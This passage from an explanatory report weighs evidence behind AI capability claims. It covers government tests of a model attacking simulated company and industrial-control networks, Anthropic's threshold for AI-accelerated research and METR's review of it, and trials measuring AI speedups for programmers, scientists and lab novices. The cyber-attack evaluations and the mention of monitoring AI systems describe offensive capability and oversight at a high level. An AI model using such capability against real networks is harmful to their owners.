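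The UK government also simplified a research finding when it warned businesses, according to IoT Insider, that AI capability was doubling roughly every four months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months, and only for the length of self-contained hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time on a fixed budget, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer.

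For hacking, "roughly every four months" may not be an exaggeration, because Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they are the start of a faster trend. But a shop owner who reads that "AI capability" doubles every four months may expect her bookkeeping software to improve at that rate, and AISI didn't measure progress in bookkeeping.

### What the independent tests found

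AISI's main test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. The early version of Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The launch version completed it in 6 of 10.

With only ten attempts, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves an industrial control system, provides better evidence of a difference. Neither the early version nor any other model could complete it, but the launch version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

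Both simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because nobody was defending the networks and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the scores came from AI companies' own documents, so this is only partly an outside check, but the results agree with AISI's and with Anthropic's Firefox experiment.

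Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos on many benchmarks and that its release hadn't caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons why the models looked so similar. Some comparisons used the early version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models were close to the highest possible score, so their scores could differ only slightly. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a large gap in exploit development.

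The claim that Mythos was a leap in exploiting flaws held up well. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called Mythos "a step-change" in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They work for the company that made it, but the outside evidence supports them.

The claim of a leap in finding flaws is much less certain. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve, and reported flaws surged at the same time as spending. The evidence that Mythos is very good at this comes largely from practitioner anecdotes by partners that Anthropic chose for early access. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos and similar models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking one's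 own systems to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. These anecdotes make it plausible that Mythos rivals all but the best humans, but nobody tested it and people on the same code for the same amount of time.

The April figure of "thousands" remains partly unconfirmed. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic, and these may not all have come from Mythos. But many findings were still awaiting review, so the April figure may turn out to be right.

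A company that started patching its software faster in April because of the launch made a good decision, even if it believed a number that nobody outside Anthropic could check. It had become easier for attackers to turn known flaws into working attacks, and a company that ignored the whole launch as marketing would have missed that change.

### Who gains from a large claim

Anthropic had reasons to make Mythos sound impressive. It planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. In October it filed for a stock listing, and investors pay more for shares in a company that seems to be ahead. A reputation for having the strongest model also helps it recruit, because many researchers want to work on that model.

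However, Anthropic gave up sales by not releasing the model to everyone. A company that only wanted to advertise could have made the same claims and still sold it. That choice makes Anthropic's stated worry about hackers more believable, though restricted access can also be good publicity.

Documents for investors need to be read differently from launch pages. A prospectus lists many risks, partly because shareholders can sue if the company omits one that later costs them money. An alarming sentence there may therefore reflect a lawyer's caution more than an engineer's opinion. But false statements also carry legal risk, so a statement of fact in a prospectus deserves more weight than the same statement in a social media post.

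### A number just below two

Safety rules can give a company a reason to make its AI sound less powerful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold can be met if capabilities improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company plans to respond by recording critical development work and using AI to watch for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems, among other things. That is expensive, and a company that has crossed its own threshold can expect questions about why it is still going ahead.

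In its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to July 15, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors the same day.

METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (measures that change before benchmark results do) implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

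The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR later estimated how much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising. Its main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who knew only that the factor was below 2 might have guessed 1.3 and concluded that the threshold was far away.

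METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. There is no public evidence that the threshold influenced Anthropic's wording, and the company gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible.

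Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had a smaller problem. Reviewing the report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". Because the survey was small, this made the evidence for low risk look a little stronger than it was. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. The lack of such reports was reasonable evidence because so many people were using the model.

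Anthropic's other public claims from those months sound much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports the company's disclosure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. This is compatible with a factor below 2, because writing code is only part of research and an experiment that takes minutes to program may still need days of computing. But people can quote either the 80% or the "not yet", depending on whether they want to show that AI is transforming research.

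On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic's statement counts against the view that it will always claim to be below the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz had predicted that AI companies would modify or ignore a threshold if crossing it seemed harmless, and would act as if they had crossed one if a model was obviously dangerous but technically fell short.

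METR's result lost its qualifications as it spread. Most of the assessment team thought that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning that the estimate was for well-specified tasks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) went further, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. According to its subtitle, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She may be right about the threshold, but most of the evidence that could settle it was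 redacted.

### Sceptical numbers travel too

People who doubt AI's usefulness also have favourite anecdotes. Stenberg's verdict that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" came from one scan of one program that had already been searched unusually thoroughly, but people cited it in arguments about the model as a whole. Critics can gain readers by discrediting a famous claim, and rival companies can gain customers.

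METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, is probably the most quoted sceptical result. It was a careful measurement of 16 people using the tools of early 2025 on projects they knew very well. People were still repeating it in 2026 as proof that AI slows programmers down, long after the tools had changed. Most of these arguments refer only to "AI" without specifying a model, so it is easy to miss how old the evidence is.

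Some people erred in the opposite direction with METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, by reporting an 18% gain as proven. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more, so the result didn't rule out a small slowdown. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was only 4% less time. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

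## Why people misjudge how much AI speeds them up

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial took longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them faster. They were experienced and had no product to promote. People's claims about how much AI speeds up their own work can therefore be wrong before any company or reporter repeats them.

Speed gains are hard to judge because calculating one requires an estimate of how long the task would have taken without AI. In an analysis of programmers' sessions with coding agents, METR (2026) divides that estimate by the estimated time the task takes with AI. An engineer who finishes a job in two hours with an agent can check that time against a clock, but she has to guess how long the job would have taken without the agent. If she guesses six hours when she would have needed three, she reports a gain of 3x instead of 1.5x. She can't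 check her guess by repeating the job, because she now knows how to do it.

### Sixteen programmers and a coin

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compared how long programmers took on tasks when they were allowed to use AI and when they were not. Between February and June 2025, 16 programmers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

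The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had taken 80 minutes with it but had taken 119. Outside experts were even further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%.

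The programmers misjudged how much difference AI made, even though they were fairly good at judging how long tasks took. Their forecasts correlated with actual task times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also kept good records of their hours. The 19% slowdown is based on the hours they reported for each task, and when Becker and colleagues checked a subset against screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the reports.

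A difference of this size is hard to notice from personal experience, because one task may take ten minutes and the next four hours for reasons unrelated to AI. Each participant completed only about 15 of the 246 tasks. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so one person's confidence interval would be roughly four times as wide as the interval for all the tasks, which only just excluded zero.

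One participant wrote about the experience in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. The researchers' interval for this programmer's individual result ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup, so even a complete record of the programmer's own tasks couldn't settle whether AI had helped or hindered. The overall result surprised the participant, who accepted it as a reason to be less confident about feeling faster now, but thought some readers were generalising too far from it.

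Becker and colleagues gave the same warning. Their participants knew their code very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines, which made it harder for AI to help. The results are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools are also long out of date, and METR's second trial, which used newer ones, suggested a speedup. The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

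The current size of that gap is unknown. In its 2026 survey report, METR knew of only this study comparing people's estimates with a field experiment on the same people. Broader evidence points in the same direction but is less direct. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and productivity. Of 90 results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of 77 results based on objective measures. The two sets of results often covered different outcomes, and some papers contributed several results, so the reviewers call their statistical test exploratory.

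Survey wording can add to the difference. Wittig and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that the tool made things worse. A survey that offers only this statement cannot clearly record a slowdown.

### Waiting, checking and comfort

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to see how programmers spent their time. When the programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI's output and 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. Together, these tasks took nearly eight minutes an hour, mostly in stretches too short to remember. One programmer said he never waited more than "like 20 seconds", while another said he went on Twitter while he waited.

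Failed attempts are easy to forget too. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. One of them "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work himself. If he later remembers that task as one he did by hand, his impression of AI won't include the lost hour. But nobody has shown that this kind of forgetting caused the misjudgement. Becker and colleagues think unreliable output probably contributed to the slowdown, but they found the evidence on waiting unclear.

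Work can also feel faster because it is easier. One participant said tasks with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the programmers continued to use Cursor. They may have been willing to give up some speed for comfort, which is a good reason to use a tool but not evidence that it made them faster.

Some people can distinguish between liking an AI tool and saving time with it. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, around 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite reporting that they saved only 30 minutes a week. These estimates could still be too high or too low, but these engineers evidently didn't claim large time savings just because they liked the tool. A post that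 praises an AI tool without mentioning time is therefore weak evidence about speed.

Agents have made it harder to say how long a job took. If an agent works for an hour and the engineer spends 50 minutes of it on something else, she could reasonably say that the job took either ten minutes or an hour. METR says some programmers in its second trial had trouble reporting their time for this reason.

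Agents also produce far more output for people to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone who skips most of that reading saves time now but may lose some of it later fixing a mistake, and by then may not connect the repair with the agent.

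The checking didn't cancel out the benefit, at least by the company's own measures. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic sells those tools, and more output isn't always more value, but measured output is better evidence than employees' reports of how much faster they felt.

### A threefold speed gain that adds a fifth

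People also misjudge uplift because AI changes which tasks they do. Without AI, a hypothetical researcher would spend her whole 40-hour week on experiments. With AI, she finishes the same experiments in 32 hours and spends the other eight building dashboards and small tools. These would have taken her 80 hours without AI, so she would never have started them. They are worth about as much to her team as eight hours of her experiments done without AI.

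| Work in one week | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take without AI | Value, in hours of experiments done without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Dashboards and small tools | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 48 |

Suppose a researcher can truthfully say that her week's work would have taken three times as long without AI, a speed gain of 3x. But she produced 48 units of value with AI and would have produced 40 without it, so her value gain is 1.2x. If she counts only the experiments, which she would have done anyway, her speed gain is 1.25x.

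In a more extreme case from METR's survey report, someone spends 10% of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't help with the other 90%, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's staff surveys overestimate their gains because they think about the tasks they now do with AI, including ones they would otherwise have skipped.

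Work that people used to skip can be important. According to Brinsa, a researcher at Anthropic told METR that staff had skipped some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. One of those ideas could be worth more than everything else the researcher did that month. Speed can also understate the gain when AI lets someone do valuable work she couldn't do before.

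Time saved on one stage of a project may also do little for the whole project. Suppose AI lets a scientist come up with hypotheses in half the time, but her laboratory can't test any more of them than before. She saves hours every week and ends up with a longer list of untested ideas, but no more results. The list could still help her choose better experiments, but she can't tell from the hours saved whether it does.

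### What 349 technical workers reported

METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a February to April 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median reported speed gain was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

METR asked respondents three questions about value: how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, all without AI, the team would have to hire; and what fraction of the value AI accounted for. METR designed the third question to give about the same answer as the first. It didn't, so the wording alone changed the apparent gain.

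Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who had unusual views on AI, or had thought about it a lot, may have been more willing to finish a long survey. About 70% of participants were paid, which probably brought in some people who didn't care much about the subject, but payment can't make the sample representative.

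METR's employees reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate. But they could instead have given too much weight to an old result, or AI could have helped less with their work. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, because METR didn't measure what any of the groups would have produced without AI.

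The survey participants also looked back to March 2025 and estimated that AI had then increased the value of their work by 1.3x. The programmers in the trial believed at the time that AI had cut their working time by 20%, a similar speed gain of 1.25x, but the trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people doing different work, so their 1.3x may have been right, but the trial's result gives some reason to suspect that they overestimated.

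METR looked closely at the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what agents could do didn't match its own experience. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

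This check is informative about claims of 10x but much less so about the median. The seven highest of 349 answers will tend to be large overestimates, even if most of the others were accurate. METR also relied on its own impressions for most of the seven, which it acknowledges left a lot of room for bias. It considers the median answers plausible but thinks people might have given lower ones after more thought.

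Another way to test such answers is to ask what people would give up to keep AI tools. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep them for one month. METR treats this as weak evidence, because nobody had to pay and an employer receives much of the value of an employee's work. An employee might also pay for a month that was easier but no more productive.

METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers about how much AI increases staff productivity, because they may be less biased than the people doing the work. Managers still have to imagine what their team would have done without AI, but they may know better than engineers whether extra output, such as more dashboards, was worth having.

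### Twelve times faster at a company moving twice as fast

The gap between personal and company-level figures is especially large at Anthropic. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped them up about 12x on average, according to Brinsa. At about the same time, most of METR's assessment team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

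METR's main estimate of 1.9x comes partly from an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on assumptions about how task difficulty varies, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4x if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic had also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

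The polls and the index measure different things, so they don't have to agree. Suppose an experiment takes five days of a researcher's work and then five days of computing. If AI makes her work 12 times as fast, her part takes about 0.4 days, and the whole experiment takes about 5.4 days instead of ten. Her report of a 12-fold speedup is accurate, but the experiment finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Faster experiments may also produce nothing that improves the next model.

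Cotra argues that the company is unlikely to have doubled its pace unless its researchers became much more than twice as fast. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of 2 to 3. Better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. She assumes that these matter about equally, so progress grows with the square root of the work done. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times faster. They also need a larger speedup to keep up the pace as they use up the easy ideas, which brings her rough estimate to 10x, close to the 12x from the polls.

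That match depends heavily on assuming that work and computing power are equally important. In this kind of model, progress is proportional to Lᵃ, where L is the amount of work and a is its importance relative to computing power. Cotra's calculation uses a = 0.5. Before any adjustment for harder ideas, researchers would have to be only about 3 to 5 times faster with a = 0.7, but 10 to 39 times faster with a = 0.3. The match also depends on the starting figure. If overall progress was only 1.4 times as fast, and training compute and algorithms had previously contributed equally, her method with a = 0.5 gives about 3x, which would make the 12x look like a large overestimate.

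People also disagree about what Anthropic's code figures show. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, all his economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

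Earlier surveys of Anthropic's staff also gave high figures. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that employees who had thought about the question in detail estimated that their work had sped up by closer to 1.5x than 4x. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the answer options were too coarse. An emoji poll is even less formal, and a few very high votes can raise its average a lot.

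But people who discounted the reports from inside Anthropic also made mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. If METR's central estimate is right, they were too sceptical, even though the staff's 12x figure would have been a poor guide to the company's overall pace.

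Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, but it calls this estimate subjective, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but Brinsa quotes him as saying "it's hard to say exactly how much".

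## What controlled uplift studies measure and what they miss

Controlled uplift studies compare groups working with and without AI, and the best of them use random assignment. They compare groups because nobody can rerun a month at Anthropic without AI to see how much faster its research goes with AI.

### What random assignment removes

Suppose an engineer lists her next hundred jobs, and a coin flip decides for each one whether she may use an agent. The jobs that suit the agent will fall about equally into both groups, so she can't make it look good by choosing what to give it. Her own skill affects both groups too. Jobs that go badly still count, because they were listed in advance.

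The coin flip makes the two sets of jobs comparable, but a study can use one and still lack other safeguards. Writing the list first keeps the failures in the count, and she needs a clock so that she doesn't rely on her memory of how long each job took. Many researchers also register their plan in advance, which makes it harder for them to change what counts as a success after seeing the results.

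*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists 33 recommendations for studies of this kind. Proper random assignment supports the claim that access to AI caused a difference between the groups, but it doesn't establish that the outcome was worth measuring or that the result would hold for other people, models or tasks. The guidelines therefore treat a single study as evidence about one combination of model, users and work.

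Random assignment also has no effect on jobs that never make it onto the list. This became the main problem in METR's second trial.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started the trial in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source programmers. Ten had taken part in METR's first trial, which had measured a slowdown, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each.

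The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, so a reader who saw only these numbers might conclude that AI made little difference to most participants.

Between 30% and 50% of the programmers in METR's study said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Other programmers refused to join the study. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse, but METR thinks the main reason was that programmers now expected more from AI.

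A hypothetical programmer has 40 tasks. AI barely helps with 30 of them, but it cuts the other ten from eight hours each to two.

| Tasks | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary tasks | 60 | 57 | 5% |
| 10 tasks that suit AI | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| All 40 | 140 | 77 | 45% |

A large enough trial will show that AI cuts her hours by 45% if she submits all 40 tasks, but by only 5% if she withholds the ten that suit AI. She might withhold them because a coin flip could leave her doing 80 hours of tedious work without AI. Even if the researchers randomized perfectly and timed every task to the second, they would still get 5%, which is correct for the 30 tasks she submitted.

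Even the 45% is only a gain in speed. The gain in the value of her work could be smaller if she would have skipped some of those ten tasks without AI.

There is also a limit to how large a gain the withheld tasks could hide. For this programmer to be ten times as fast overall, those tasks would have to take up nearly nine-tenths of her hours, even if AI did them instantly. METR's programmers withheld only some of their tasks. This could easily hide a substantial gain, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between a 4% saving and the very large speedups some people report.

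Some participants also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the tasks that are going slowly, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it is. Differences in quality are harder to interpret. Some programmers wrote a different amount of documentation or tests when they had AI, and a timing study would count an extra hour of testing as slower work.

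METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the gain for these programmers and only very weak evidence about its size. It has considered giving everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from choosing what to submit but make the work less like their real jobs. Another option is to assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. But the keenest AI users would be even less willing to sign up, and METR would need more people because differences in skill between programmers would no longer cancel out.

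### More code without much more software

Researchers can avoid the problem of unwilling participants by studying what companies do anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that track their engineers' work through the analytics company Jellyfish. The data cover about 300 million events, from code changes to calendar meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026.

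The firms started using AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change in a firm's work after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted. The table gives their estimates for assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, and for agents.

| Measure of coding | Change with assistants | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
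| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |

All three increases with agents were statistically significant, but only the one in commits was with assistants.

Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as complete. These rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The firms could have been completing bigger tasks rather than more of them, so they also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that the tasks had grown.

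Much of the extra code got held up in review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An engineer at one of these firms could truthfully report writing 30% more code while her colleagues spent more of their week reading it.

The dates when these firms adopted AI were not randomly assigned. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on things like legal and security approval, which have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a firm that was about to expand might also have bought agents sooner, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely used the new tools, so the effect on regular users was probably larger.

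Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar pattern in a separate study. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than developers without AI. The 30% rise in releases is still a big gain. More apps also reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

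### Free access for 400 social scientists

Scientists also report large time savings. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. If so, we might expect them to produce more research.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial, begun in March, in which Anthropic gave 400 social scientists who analyse data free access to Claude Code for two months. Over half a year, they began 14% more data-based projects than a control group, but they did not produce significantly more papers.

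*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the control group had 560 people and that about 80% of each group answered the final survey. The estimated increase in papers was 3.5%, with a confidence interval from a 6.4% decrease to a 14.5% increase. An automated grader, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the two groups' papers similar marks for quality.

Six months is a short time in academic publishing. A project started in April may still be waiting for data in September, so the extra projects could still lead to extra papers, or they could end up as half-finished analyses. Faisal suggests that the real bottlenecks may be choosing good questions, getting data and writing, and faster coding does little to help with those.

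The study compared researchers who got free access to AI with researchers who didn't, which is not the same as comparing research with and without AI. Only 42% of those with free access said they used AI for analysis, and 35% of the control group said they did too. After the free months ended, 31% of the first group and 14% of the control group paid for Claude Max, the subscription that includes Claude Code.

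These overlaps can make a large effect look small. Suppose subscribers post 30% more papers than they would have without the subscription, and 31% of the first group subscribe, compared with 14% of the second. The first group as a whole would then post only about 5% more papers than the second. The trial's estimate of 3.5% is close to that, and its interval easily includes 5%. So the trial is good evidence about the effect of offering researchers two free months, but it can't exclude a sizeable benefit for those who take up the tool and keep using it.

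Anthropic also followed 248 researchers who had chosen to use coding agents before the trial began. Faisal reports that they started 24% more projects than non-users and posted 27% more papers, which also scored higher on quality. Anyone who compared users with non-users in a university department would find a similar gap and could easily credit the agents with all of it.

The randomised result suggests that much of the gap existed for other reasons. People who try new tools early are not a random sample, and they may already be more productive or better funded. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as ...* reports that 39% of economists had adopted coding agents, the highest share of any field, and that men used them more than twice as often as women, even within the same discipline and career stage. But selection may not explain the whole gap. Early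 adopters had more time to learn the tools and presumably used them more than someone with a two-month trial, so some of their 27% could be a real effect of AI.

Anthropic donated the accounts, used its own model as the grader and published the results, all of which would normally be reasons to suspect bias. But the company reported that its product had produced no clear increase in papers, so it is unlikely to have deliberately skewed the results in the product's favor.

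AI helps much more when the task is narrow and has a clear end. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised experiment on reproducing published research, which means rerunning a paper's code and checking that it gives the same results. The experiment covered 20 papers in machine learning and social science, and people working with an AI agent finished in less than half the time.

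The true difference was probably bigger, because the experiment had a three-hour limit. One in five sessions without AI reached the limit before the person finished, whereas every session with AI ended in time. Suppose that eight in ten people without AI need two hours and the other two need six. Their true average is 2.8 hours, but with a three-hour limit the researchers record 2.2. If people with AI take one hour, the measured speed gain is 2.2x and the real one is 2.8x.

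A social scientist might therefore reproduce a colleague's results twice as fast and still publish no more papers that year.

### Novices in a laboratory

Governments want to know whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous biological work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for a sensitive procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

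Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Nine completions are far too few to show that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

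Partial progress gave the researchers more data than completions did. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight than the planned one.

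Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful than they had first thought, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner things that are hard to put into text.

Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on sets of difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts with only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three.

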